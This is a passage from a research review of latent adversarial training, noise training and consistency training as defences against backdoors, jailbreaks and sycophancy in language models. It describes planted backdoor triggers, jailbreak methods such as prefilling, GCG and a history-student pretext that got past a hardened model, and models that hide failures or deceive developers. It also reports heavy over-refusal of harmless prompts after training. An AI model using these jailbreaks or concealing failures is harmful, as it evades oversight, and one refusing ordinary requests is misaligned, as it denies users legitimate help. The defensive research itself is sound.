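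The method could also teach a model to hide its failures better, because a model can withstand the Surgeon either by becoming safe or by computing the dangerous condition in a form the Surgeon cannot find. Jermyn accepts that training pushes towards internals that are harder to attack and hopes that the result is real robustness. Jermyn considers the method useless for a model that has already learned to deceive its developers, and says that training must include it from the start, while any switch is still simple. The experiments that followed instead planted the faults first and applied the perturbations afterwards.

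### How Casper and colleagues tested it

In 2024, Casper and colleagues ran the first test of whether latent adversarial training could remove faults that did not show up in the training data. They used one image classifier, one text classifier and one chatbot. Researchers had previously used the method in vision, mostly to make models resist small pixel changes with less computation.

In each experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned a model on data containing backdoors. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with adversarial perturbations of the input, adversarial perturbations of a hidden layer (LAT), or random perturbations of that layer. The clean data contained no backdoor triggers and no examples from the attacks used for testing.

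| Experiment | Planted backdoors | Clean training data | Harm information in the clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs | Four added patches and four natural image features, each leading to a wrong label | Photographs with correct labels | None |
| DeBERTa-v3-large on injury descriptions | Eight sentences with wrong labels, each repeated 250 times | Passages with correct labels | Labels for which passages describe an injury |
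| Llama-2-7B-chat on Anthropic-HH | Eight keywords, each followed by a nonsense sentence | 10,000 preferred responses | The removal of rejected responses |
| Llama-2-7B-chat on BeaverTails | The same eight keywords and sentences | 10,000 harmless responses | The removal of responses labelled harmful |

Only the photographs involve no harm information at all, and misclassifying a photograph is not a harm in the sense that matters for chatbots.

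Making a model more robust often worsens its ordinary performance, so the researchers repeated each kind of training with several perturbation sizes and saved the model at several points. They then looked at the *Pareto frontier*, which consists of the saved models that no other saved model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. A larger area under this frontier means better trade-offs between robustness and ordinary performance.

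Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by comparing clean and robust performance across layers. A developer facing unknown attacks could not measure robustness to them in this way. For the injury classifier, the researchers compared layers using the same test of human-written attacks that they used to judge the method. Their results therefore show what LAT can achieve at a well-chosen layer. The choice may not have mattered much for that classifier, since most early layers did fairly well, with the third of 24 the best.

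### Images: large gains, and uneven transfer between attacks

In the image experiment, every model on the frontiers was trained with LAT. LAT increased the area under the frontier by more than adversarial training on pixels did. Its increase was 68% larger for held-out attacks and for backdoors with added patches, and 1.5% larger for backdoors with natural features. These figures do not mean that accuracy rose by 68 points. If pixel training enlarged an area by 10 units, for example, a 68% larger increase would be 16.8 units.

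Random perturbations of the same size, applied to the same layer, produced no model on any of the three frontiers, so the search for a damaging direction mattered. The advantage on natural-feature backdoors was very small, however, which is a reason for caution. Perhaps perturbation training has more trouble separating a natural feature from the false label attached to it, because recognising natural features already helps the classifier, whereas a patch is foreign to the photograph.

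The layer that Casper and colleagues perturbed in ResNet-50 is also surprising given Jermyn's advice. It came after all the residual blocks, with only an averaging step and a final linear classifier left before the output. Jermyn expected an adversary so near the output to win too easily for the training to be useful. The training was evidently useful in this network, which suggests that the right place to perturb depends on the architecture and the task.

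The held-out attacks came from a 2019 collection by Kaufmann and colleagues, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries*. Casper and colleagues used 18 of its 20 attacks. They left out two standard methods that make small pixel changes, because adversarial training on pixels uses such changes. The remaining attacks show how far protection against one type of perturbation extends to another.

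Robustness from pixel training did not extend reliably to the held-out attacks. In most of the pixel-training runs, most of the saved models were less robust to those attacks than they had been before that training. Casper and colleagues note that Kaufmann and colleagues had found that pixel training could improve robustness to the same attacks, and it did so in some of Casper and colleagues' runs too. Pixel training can raise or lower robustness to these attacks, depending on the perturbation size and on when training stops. A developer who measured only robustness to small pixel changes would not see which had happened.

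Robustness is always relative to some set of changes. Training a model to be stable under one set can leave it vulnerable to another, or even make it more vulnerable. This can happen even in vision, where perturbations are easier to define. The problem matters for language models because they face many kinds of attack.

### Injury descriptions: gains of about one per cent

The text classifier was meant to detect whether a passage describes a person being injured. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had assembled the data to study how reliable a classifier could become when mistakes have serious consequences. The backdoors were eight sentences with the wrong label in the poisoned data. One described a robot doctor healing someone without complications but was labelled as an injury.

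The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher injury score to a randomly chosen passage with an injury than to a randomly chosen passage without one. For held-out attacks, they used passages that people had written to fool a classifier.

LAT improved the area under the frontier by 1.1% more than the alternative for the human-written attacks and by 1.0% more for the backdoors. It did best where clean and robust performance were fairly balanced. Elsewhere, models from the other kinds of training did as well or better, including some trained with random perturbations. Such small differences give little reason to prefer LAT, particularly since Casper and colleagues found it less predictable and harder to configure.

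The gap may be smaller partly because the alternative was itself a form of activation training. A gradient can change a pixel slightly but not a word, so the researchers perturbed the embeddings instead and treated this as the counterpart of pixel training. They acknowledge that embeddings are in a sense the first layer of activations. The image experiment compared training on inputs with training on a late hidden layer, while the text experiments compared training at two fairly early points inside the network.

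### Llama: the same backdoors, opposite results

In the chatbot experiments, each backdoor paired a word from the radio alphabet with a nonsense sentence. "Golf", for example, led to a sentence about taking a sideways walk in a park. The researchers inserted each pair into 25 of the desirable examples, which poisoned about 1% of the 20,000 first-stage examples. They then measured the model's loss on desirable and undesirable responses not used in training, and on the backdoor sentences. A good result was a low loss on the desirable responses and a high loss on the other two.

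On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of response pairs in which people preferred one to the other, no method raised the loss on rejected responses without also raising it on preferred ones. Casper and colleagues infer that the preferred and rejected responses were very similar. The distinction was clearer in BeaverTails, which labels responses as harmless or harmful, and there LAT did better than embedding training at every point on the frontier. Perturbation training could thus make undesirable text less likely without using any of it in the second stage, provided the desirable examples differed enough from the undesirable ones.

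The results for removing backdoors were less consistent. LAT did better than embedding training on Anthropic-HH but worse on BeaverTails, although the backdoors were identical. BeaverTails was the only experiment in which embedding training did better overall. The clean data evidently affected the result, and the researchers do not explain how to predict which method will work better with which data.

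Worse, some settings strengthened the backdoors. With certain perturbation sizes and stopping points, all three kinds of training lowered the model's loss on the backdoor sentences, making the model more likely to produce them. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported a similar effect from adversarial training on deceptive models. The researchers could see which settings went wrong because they had planted the backdoors and could test them. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, and could stop training when the backdoor is stronger than before.

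Loss is also an indirect measure of whether a backdoor is gone. Suppose the loss on each token of a nonsense sentence rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which is a large increase. The probability of each token falls from about 0.90 to 0.61, but each is still more likely than all the alternatives combined, so a model that always chooses the most likely token would reproduce the sentence exactly. The experiments show how training changed the backdoors' strength, but not how often the finished model would have followed them. Sheshadri and colleagues later measured behaviour directly, using backdoors that make a model give harmful help.

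The 2024 experiments support the narrow claim that perturbing activations can sometimes weaken a fault that the training data do not reveal. The strongest support comes from the image experiments, and the chatbot results are mixed. The experiments did not include jailbreaks, and the largest model was Llama-2-7B-chat, so they do not prove that untargeted LAT stops unknown jailbreaks.

### Random noise in safety-trained chatbots

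Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, studied how random perturbations affect refusal. They first used noise as an attack. While a model answers a harmful request, the attack draws a random number for each activation in one layer, rescales these numbers to match the mean and spread of the layer's activations, and adds them to those activations. They tested this on 12 openly available models with 100 harmful requests, one layer at a time.

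The noise often broke refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 96% of the requests got a harmful answer at one layer or another, and 41% did at the most vulnerable single layer. The 41% figure better indicates what a single disturbance does, because the 96% figure allows the attacker one attempt at each layer. A gradient-based version of the attack raised the single-layer rate to 82%, which is consistent with the image experiment, where a search also outperformed noise.

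The rescaling makes these disturbances large, although Gu and colleagues describe them as minor. Because the noise has the same mean and spread as the activations, it also has the same magnitude. In a space of thousands of dimensions, it is also nearly perpendicular to them, so adding it turns the activations by roughly 45 degrees. The result shows that refusal is fragile under heavy internal noise, but it does not show that a slight disturbance is enough to break it.

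Their defence, *layer-wise adversarial patch training*, trains a model under the same noise. It works as follows:

1. Attack each layer with noise and collect the cases in which a judge, another language model, finds that a safe answer has become unsafe.
2. Add fresh noise at the layer where the attack succeeded.
3. Train the model to give its original safe answer despite the noise, for 20 updates in all.
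4. Average the new weights with the old ones, giving the new weights as large a share as possible (up to one half) without lowering accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning by more than five percentage points.

Despite its name, the method is adversarial only in selecting examples and layers for which noise has already caused a failure. No adversary chooses the direction of the noise during training. The method uses harmful requests, the model's own safe answers and the judge's labels, which keep harmful answers out of the training targets. This puts it near the second rung of the ranking by harm information, alongside ThinkSafe.

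The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after training. The noise column shows results for the most vulnerable layer, on test cases that Gu and colleagues set aside. AdvBench and HEx-PHI are two collections of harmful requests, and the AdvBench test left out the requests used to build the training data.

| Model | Noise attack | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Share of new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
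| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 33% → 20% | 42.9% → 42.1% | 20.2% → 20.1% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60% → 28% | 21.4% → 18.3% | 19.7% → 16.1% | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 44% → 25% | 24.5% → 16.9% | 43.7% → 9.1% | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% → 13% | 7.4% → 1.9% | 62.8% → 15.7% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 40% → 20% | 38.8% → 33.3% | 62.0% → 14.7% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% → 30% | 45.5% → 44.5% | 37.1% → 33.4% | 0.1 |

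All the rates fell, but by very different amounts. Both Qwen models improved substantially on the two collections of requests. Llama-3.2-3B-Base became clearly more resistant to noise but hardly changed on either collection, so stability under noise did not guarantee safer answers to new requests. The change for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under noise is too small to interpret with confidence, because the original attack's single-layer success rate on that model ranged from 42% to 65% across three random seeds.

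The AdvBench and HEx-PHI figures are also hard to compare with ordinary use, because Gu and colleagues do not state whether they perturbed the activations in these tests. They report very low success rates for the Instruct models on plain requests, so the 45.5% rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that they did. If so, the figures mainly show that resistance to the kind of noise used in training carried over to new requests.

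More importantly, the experiment has no comparison in which the same models train on the same harmful requests and safe answers without noise. Twenty updates of plain refusal training might account for much of the improvement, especially in the base models, which started with little safety training. Running that comparison and testing both versions on jailbreaks absent from their training would separate the effect of the noise from that of the examples.

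## Which protects better against jailbreaks, and at what cost?

Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar comparison using adversarial perturbations instead of noise. They trained three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data: one with refusal fine-tuning alone, one with that plus an untargeted adversary, and one with that plus a targeted adversary.

The researchers then tested each version with six attacks. The simplest is a direct request. In a *prefilling* attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and the model continues from there. AutoPrompt, a predecessor of GCG, also uses gradients to choose tokens to add to the request. The other three are PAIR, GCG, and GCG combined with many sample exchanges. The training data contained no jailbreak texts, so every attack except the direct request was held out from training.

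The table gives the attack success rate according to StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that uses GPT-4o. Each figure for a trained model is the mean of three runs, and the last row is a simple average over the six attacks.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal fine-tuning | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
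| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many sample exchanges | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 19.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 1.8% |

Targeted LAT had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate on every attack. Sheshadri and colleagues describe untargeted LAT as comparable or slightly worse on most attacks and much worse on prefilling and GCG. This slightly understates the gap, since PAIR also succeeded three times as often against untargeted LAT as against targeted LAT.

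Untargeted LAT does not clearly beat refusal fine-tuning either, although it takes nine times as much computation. It did better against PAIR and the attack that uses many sample exchanges, but prefilling succeeded almost three times as often and GCG about twice as often. Its average is worse only because of prefilling. Across the other five attacks, the average success rate is 3.6% against untargeted LAT and 4.5% against refusal fine-tuning.

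### Why the untargeted adversary left gaps

The toy model from earlier suggests a reason, though nobody has tested it on these models. All three versions include the away term, which trains the model to suppress harmful answers but has little effect when the harmful answer is already very unlikely. In the toy model, an untargeted adversary that makes the model produce gibberish nearly eliminates this term, reducing it from 0.11 to 0.005, while a targeted adversary raises it to 0.69.

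This should matter most for prefilling and GCG attacks. A prefilling attack supplies the beginning of a harmful answer, and GCG searches for a string that makes such a beginning likely. A model that has learned to start with a refusal, but has had little training against continuing a harmful answer, would be vulnerable to both. Against both attacks, untargeted LAT does worst, refusal fine-tuning is in the middle and targeted LAT does best, which is the same order as in the toy model.

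### How far to trust the success rates

The choice of grader matters for Llama-3 too. Under HarmBench's grader, PAIR succeeded 54.0% of the time against the original Llama-3 model, 60.3% after refusal fine-tuning and 9.3% after targeted LAT. Under both graders, refusal fine-tuning gave no protection against PAIR and targeted LAT gave a good deal. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report results for untargeted LAT under HarmBench's grader.

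Sheshadri and colleagues checked responses by hand and estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks StrongREJECT counted as successful were false positives. The difference between 0.7% and 0.0% therefore means very little, but the one between 37.5% and 6.8% on prefilling is large enough that a fair amount of error would not erase it.

A model with a low rate on six attacks can still be fooled in other ways. The researchers got past the targeted version of Llama-3 by posing as someone learning twentieth-century history who had heard of Molotov cocktails at school and wanted to know their history and how to make one. The prompt contains no odd strings and doesn't need a second model to rewrite it.

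### Perturbations instead of attack texts

On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted LAT with embedding attacks alone and with R2D2, the method that trains on GCG strings. These are the success rates under HarmBench's grader, with computation relative to refusal fine-tuning:

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.0% | 59.4% | 41.7% | none |
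| R2D2 | 18.0% | 21.5% | 2.8% | 6,558 |
| Embedding attacks | 17.7% | 14.6% | 8.0% | 9 |
| Embedding attacks with targeted LAT | 5.0% | 12.2% | 1.8% | 9 |

Adding the deeper perturbations made a clear difference on PAIR and GCG. The difference on prefilling is smaller than the variation between runs.

The GCG column is the best evidence here that perturbations can replace some harm information. Most of R2D2's computation went to generating GCG strings, yet targeted LAT resisted GCG about as well without training on any of them. Targeted LAT also did much better than R2D2 against PAIR. A developer who has harmful requests, refusals and harmful answers may therefore gain little from adding a library of attack texts. Combining the two methods might still help, but training became unstable when Sheshadri and colleagues tried it.

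The computation figures are counts of forward and backward passes through the model, and R2D2 needed about 730 times as many as LAT. These counts don't reflect how many passes a processor can run at once. R2D2 used about 36 times as many processor-hours as LAT.

### Target-free latent adversarial training

The harmful answers look important so far, because the adversary without them was much weaker. But Chen and colleagues built a strong adversary that learns a whole set of perturbation directions at once and doesn't use harmful answers as targets. They argue that targeted LAT keeps drawing the model towards much the same kind of harmful answer, while real jailbreaks produce many kinds, including role-play, code and answers in other languages.

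One round of their training works as follows:

1. Start with 64 random directions, each of length 1.
2. Take eight harmful requests. For each direction, add it to the activations at layer 10, multiplied by a fixed strength λ, and record how the activations at layer 20 change.
3. Average each direction's change over the eight requests. The 64 averages form the columns of a matrix *C*.
4. Adjust the directions for ten steps to make the *nuclear norm* of *C* as large as possible.
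5. Update the model 20 times, training it to refuse harmful requests under these perturbations and to answer harmless ones as the original model would.

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. If *c*ₖ is the column for direction *k*, then

‖*C*‖\* ≤ Σ ‖*c*ₖ‖,

and the two sides are equal only when the columns are all at right angles to each other. Suppose there are two directions and each changes the deeper activations by a distance of 1. If the two changes are identical, the nuclear norm is √2, or about 1.41. If they are at right angles, it is 2. Maximising it therefore favours directions that have large effects and different effects.

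Averaging over requests adds a third requirement, which is that a direction must change the activations for all eight requests in a similar way. If it changes the activations for two requests by the same amount but in opposite ways, those changes average to zero.

The search mostly found harmful behaviour, even though this objective doesn't refer to harm and pushing the model into gibberish would also change its activations a great deal. In a trace that Chen and colleagues report, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% under the random starting directions to 72% after two steps, then stayed between 62% and 72%. The harmful outputs also became more varied, with some learned directions leading to code, some to role-play and some to other languages.

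The averaging may explain why this adversary did better than an untargeted one, because a perturbation that garbles each request in a different way would largely cancel out, while one that turns every refusal into compliance would not. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the outputs became less harmful once the perturbation strength λ exceeded 15, although their variety continued to rise. Chen and colleagues used λ = 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for their other two models. They tested this setting by measuring harmful outputs and jailbreak scores, so a developer who tunes it the same way needs a grader that can recognise harm.

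"Target-free" also means only that the method trains without harmful answers. It still uses 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, taken from AdvBench and the toxic part of OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. That puts it on the third rung of the ranking by harm information, one below targeted LAT and well above training on noise.

### Target-free against targeted

Chen and colleagues tested both methods with seven attacks on three models. They also tested ReFAT, which removes the model's refusal feature and likewise needs no harmful answers. The attack scores below are average StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a more useful answer to the harmful request. They cannot be compared directly with the earlier figures, which are attack success rates. CodeChameleon disguises a request by encrypting it and supplying code to decrypt it. The last column gives the share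 of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench that the model refused.

| Model | Training | Average of seven attacks | CodeChameleon | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 29.4 | 23.34 | 5.58% |
| | Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.87 | 21.51% |
| | ReFAT | 8.9 | 18.94 | 16.72% |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 6.33 | 12.48% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 15.7 | 22.34 | 9.97% |
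| | Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 19.24 | 38.44% |
| | ReFAT | 7.2 | 18.73 | 29.87% |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.2 | 8.32 | 19.52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 50.8 | 25.87 | 1.21% |
| | Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 22.81 | 4.67% |
| | ReFAT | 12.1 | 22.34 | 3.63% |
| | Target-free LAT | 5.3 | 8.88 | 4.15% |

Target-free LAT scored lower than targeted LAT in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The exception was an attack on Llama-3 that uses a few sample prompts, where target-free LAT scored 7.48 and targeted LAT scored 6.75.

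Much of the advantage comes from CodeChameleon, an attack that hardly any of the earlier training affected. On Llama-3, it accounts for about two thirds of the total difference between the two methods. Gains against the other attacks were smaller on Llama-3 and larger on Qwen and Mistral. It makes sense that an adversary that finds code-like failures on its own would help against an attack written as code.

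ReFAT performed about as well as targeted LAT on all three models, slightly better on two and slightly worse on Llama-3. So two methods with quite different adversaries have matched or beaten targeted LAT without using harmful answers, although both trained on harmful requests and refusals.

One reason for caution is that Chen and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than its competitors. Sheshadri and colleagues found LAT hard to configure and sensitive to the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbations, so a different setup might have narrowed the gap.

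### Does the variety of directions matter?

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen in four ways, holding everything else constant, to find out what made the difference. The first version used refusal fine-tuning with no perturbation. The second used a single direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer, the third used 512 learned directions, and the fourth used only the 64 of these that differed most from each other.

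Refusal fine-tuning reached the lowest training loss, and did so fastest, but that version was the most vulnerable to both perturbations and jailbreaks. The single targeted direction helped somewhat. The sets of 64 and 512 directions both helped much more, and did equally well.

The noise experiments of Gu and colleagues lacked this control. Because the refusal data were the same throughout, the improvement over refusal fine-tuning must come from the perturbations. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the variety of directions, not their number, produces the robustness. The experiment shows that 448 extra directions added nothing, but it did not test whether 64 similar directions would have done worse than 64 different ones. Nor did they try a targeted adversary with many different kinds of harmful answer, which would show whether harmful answers are a disadvantage or whether targeted LAT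 needs a wider selection of them.

Searching for many directions also takes little time. Targeted LAT takes about 0.85 seconds to find one perturbation, while the target-free method takes about 0.012 seconds per direction, or roughly 0.8 seconds for a set of 64. However, searching for the whole set uses more memory, because the processor has to hold activations for all 64 perturbed versions at once.

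### Over-refusal

Every adversarial method in these tests made the models refuse more harmless prompts, such as innocent questions about poisons or computer viruses. On Llama-3, targeted LAT raised refusals on OR-Bench from about 10% to 38%, and target-free LAT raised them to about 20%. On Mistral, the increases were only a few percentage points, and target-free LAT caused slightly more refusals than ReFAT.

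The target-free method's training data helped it on this test. The data included 1,000 harmless borderline prompts from OR-Bench itself, which were separate from the evaluation prompts but of the same kind. Chen and colleagues gave all the methods the same base models and adapter settings, but do not specify whether the others also trained on these prompts. If the others did not, some of the difference in over-refusal comes from the data.

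Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the model only on harmful requests, so it could learn to treat a perturbation as a reason to refuse. Chen and colleagues also perturb the model on harmless prompts and train it to answer them normally. This could reduce over-refusal even without the borderline prompts, but they did not test the two changes separately.

Tests of general ability show much less damage. In the Llama-3 experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The original model scored 63.8%, compared with 63.9% after refusal fine-tuning, 63.6% after untargeted LAT and 61.3% after targeted LAT. Untargeted LAT reduces the model's abilities less, which partly makes up for its weaker protection. Chen and colleagues found that the average score on three other ability tests fell by 1.3 to 4.3 points with targeted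 LAT and by 0.8 to 2.6 points with target-free LAT.

Ability tests can miss over-refusal almost completely, because their questions rarely look dangerous. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) applied targeted LAT to Qwen3-8B and stopped training when scores on ability tests began to fall. The resulting model refused 99% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a harder selection of harmless prompts, compared with 53% for the original model.

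### Two very different measurements of LAT on Llama-2

Sheshadri and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-chat answered 96.2% of harmless requests after targeted LAT. Le and colleagues, who compare their own method against LAT, report 13%, which is too low for a usable chatbot.

The two groups' other results help narrow down the cause. Each cell shows the score before and after LAT. MT-Bench uses another language model to grade answers to a set of open-ended questions, here from 0 to 1. Its scores are for the first answer in each conversation.

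| Model and measure | Sheshadri and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, harmless requests answered | 97.6% → 96.2% | 78% → 13% |
| Llama-2, MMLU | 46.4% → 45.4% | 46.4% → 43.8% |
| Llama-2, MT-Bench | 0.633 → 0.586 | 0.687 → 0.238 |
| Llama-3, harmless requests answered | 100% → 99.8% | 99% → 92% |
| Llama-3, MMLU | 63.8% → 61.3% | 63.0% → 61.3% |
| Llama-3, MT-Bench | 0.839 → 0.829 | 0.854 → 0.802 |

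The two papers used different harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write harmless requests in a similar style to their harmful ones, and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Le and colleagues used a set from HarmBench, which was evidently harder for Llama-2, since even the original model answered only 78% of it. That accounts for a gap of about 20 points between the original models, but the gap after LAT is 83 points.

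The choice of requests is an even less satisfying explanation for the difference in MT-Bench results, because both groups used this same test. They got broadly similar scores for the original Llama-2, but after LAT one group's score fell slightly and the other's fell by about two thirds. Le and colleagues also found that the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 24.4% to 7.7%. Their Llama-2 model therefore had problems well beyond its handling of suspicious requests. Its MMLU score barely changed, perhaps because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions without having to write a useful answer.

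The most likely explanation is that the groups tested different models. Sheshadri and colleagues share their models on Hugging Face, where all those listed as trained against jailbreaks are versions of Llama-3. The Llama-2 models listed there are for removing backdoors and unlearning Harry Potter, so Le and colleagues probably trained their own Llama-2 model with LAT. Their Llama-3 results are much closer to the original ones, with an identical MMLU score after LAT, as expected if they used the released model. LAT is so sensitive to its settings that a second training run on Llama-2 could easily have turned out worse.

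The system prompt, an instruction given to the model before the user's message, may have contributed. For the LAT baseline, Le and colleagues list a long one that tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or toxic content and to explain itself if a question makes no sense. This could make a model that already tends to refuse do so more often. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report which system prompt they used when they counted refusals. However, severe over-refusal can occur without a cautious system prompt. Merzouk and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the paper by Le and colleagues, told the model only that it was a helpful assistant, and their LAT model still refused 99% of the hard harmless prompts.

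Neither 96.2% nor 13% is a good general estimate of LAT's effect on Llama-2. The higher figure comes from a carefully tuned model on fairly easy requests, and the lower one from what looks like a failed or excessive training run. Separating the possible causes would require testing both models on the same harmless requests, with and without the long system prompt.

Le and colleagues found that LAT lowered Llama-3's score on GSM8K from 75.4% to 45.8%, a loss that the measures chosen by Sheshadri and colleagues could not reveal. Chen and colleagues, who included GSM8K in their average of three ability tests, found that their own version of targeted LAT lowered Llama-3's average by only two points. A 30-point drop on GSM8K alone would have lowered it by about ten points, other things being equal. How much ability a model loses under LAT seems to depend at least as much on the particular training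 run as on the method.

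## Can a model learn safety from its own answers to plain prompts?

In refusal fine-tuning and LAT, somebody supplies the answer the model should give. Consistency training instead uses the model's own answer to a plain prompt. Most chat models already refuse a harmful request when a user makes it plainly, and they answer factual questions better when the user hasn't suggested a wrong answer. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when the prompt also contains a jailbreak or a mistaken opinion.

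Like consistency training, virtual adversarial training uses the model's own output as the target, but its perturbations are numerical changes of limited size. In consistency training, a person chooses which changes to the prompt should not affect the answer, and that choice carries information about harm. For example, a request to play a character should change how a model tells a bedtime story, but not whether it explains how to build a bomb.

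### Matching answers and matching activations

Irpan and colleagues work with pairs of prompts like these:

| Problem | Plain prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | "What is 2+2?", with 5 as answer A and 4 as answer B | The same question after "I like answer A, but what do you think?" |
| Jailbreak | A request for instructions for making nitazene, a dangerous opioid | The same request after an instruction to play AIM, an amoral chatbot that never refuses |

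The simplest way to use such pairs is *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024 to reduce sycophancy. The developer gives the model the plain prompt *x*, records its answer *y*, and fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the altered prompt *x′*:

BCT loss = −log *P*(*y* | *x′*)

For a jailbreak, *y* is a refusal, so BCT applies the toward term of refusal fine-tuning to an attack text, except that the model wrote the refusal itself. For sycophancy, *y* is the model's answer when nobody offers an opinion. If that answer is wrong, BCT trains the model to keep giving it.

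Irpan and colleagues introduced a second method, *activation consistency training* (ACT), which doesn't use answers at all. It runs the original model on the plain prompt and the model in training on the altered one, then penalises the squared distance between their activations:

ACT loss = average over layers *l* and tokens *t* of ‖*h*(*x′*) − *h*⁰(*x*)‖²

Here *h* and *h*⁰ are the residual-stream activations of the two models at layer *l* and token *t*, and *h*⁰ stays fixed as the target. The average covers only the final tokens that the two prompts share, because training at every position was unstable. In the sycophancy pair, the shared ending is the whole question. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the prompts may share only the token that marks the end of the prompt, so ACT has very little to train on.

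Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, questions that included a user's wrong suggestion, and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so they apply ACT to every layer.

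The toy model from earlier shows how the two losses differ. Suppose a jailbreak moves the activations from (1, 0) to (1, 1), where the model refuses with a probability of about 0.50. The BCT loss is 0.70 and the ACT loss is 1. Training can lower the BCT loss by changing *g* so that the model also refuses at (1, 1). It can lower the ACT loss only by changing *f* so that the jailbreak no longer moves the activations. Irpan and colleagues saw a similar difference in Gemma 3 4B, where BCT increased the distance between the activations and ACT hardly changed the BCT loss.

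ACT resembles latent adversarial training, but its perturbations come from real prompts, so it doesn't train on activations that no text could produce. However, it covers only the prompt alterations that someone thought to include.

### Similar results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. They took training questions from three collections and added a user's preference for a wrong answer. This required an answer key but no written replies. The test questions came from MMLU.

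They compared BCT and ACT with fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which here trains the model to favour its answer to the plain prompt over its answer to the altered one. The table gives the share of questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong answer.

| Model | No training | Older answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
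|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

ACT and BCT scores never differed by more than 2.5 points. Both methods improved the Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 points. On Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions, BCT gained three points and ACT's gain was within the margin of error.

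Gemini kept more of its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions when trained on its own answers than on older ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, but only to 89.1% after BCT and 87.8% after ACT. Fine-tuning a strong model on a weaker model's answers can evidently make it worse at the task.

### A large difference on jailbreaks

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues altered harmful requests from HarmBench by asking for role-play, adding adversarial text before or after the request, or hiding it in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the altered one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table gives attack success rates on ClearHarm, a separate collection of harmful requests, with jailbreaks added. They did not train the Gemma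 2 models on older refusals.

| Model | No training | Older refusals | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | – | 2.2% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | – | 1.8% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 3.9% | 20.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 11.2% | 3.5% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

BCT reduced the rate on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. Jailbreaks that add text at the end may partly explain why ACT did worse than BCT, but not why ACT worked much better on Gemma 2 than on Gemma 3. The tests also mixed jailbreak types from the training data with new ones, so they do not show how well either method handles an unfamiliar attack.

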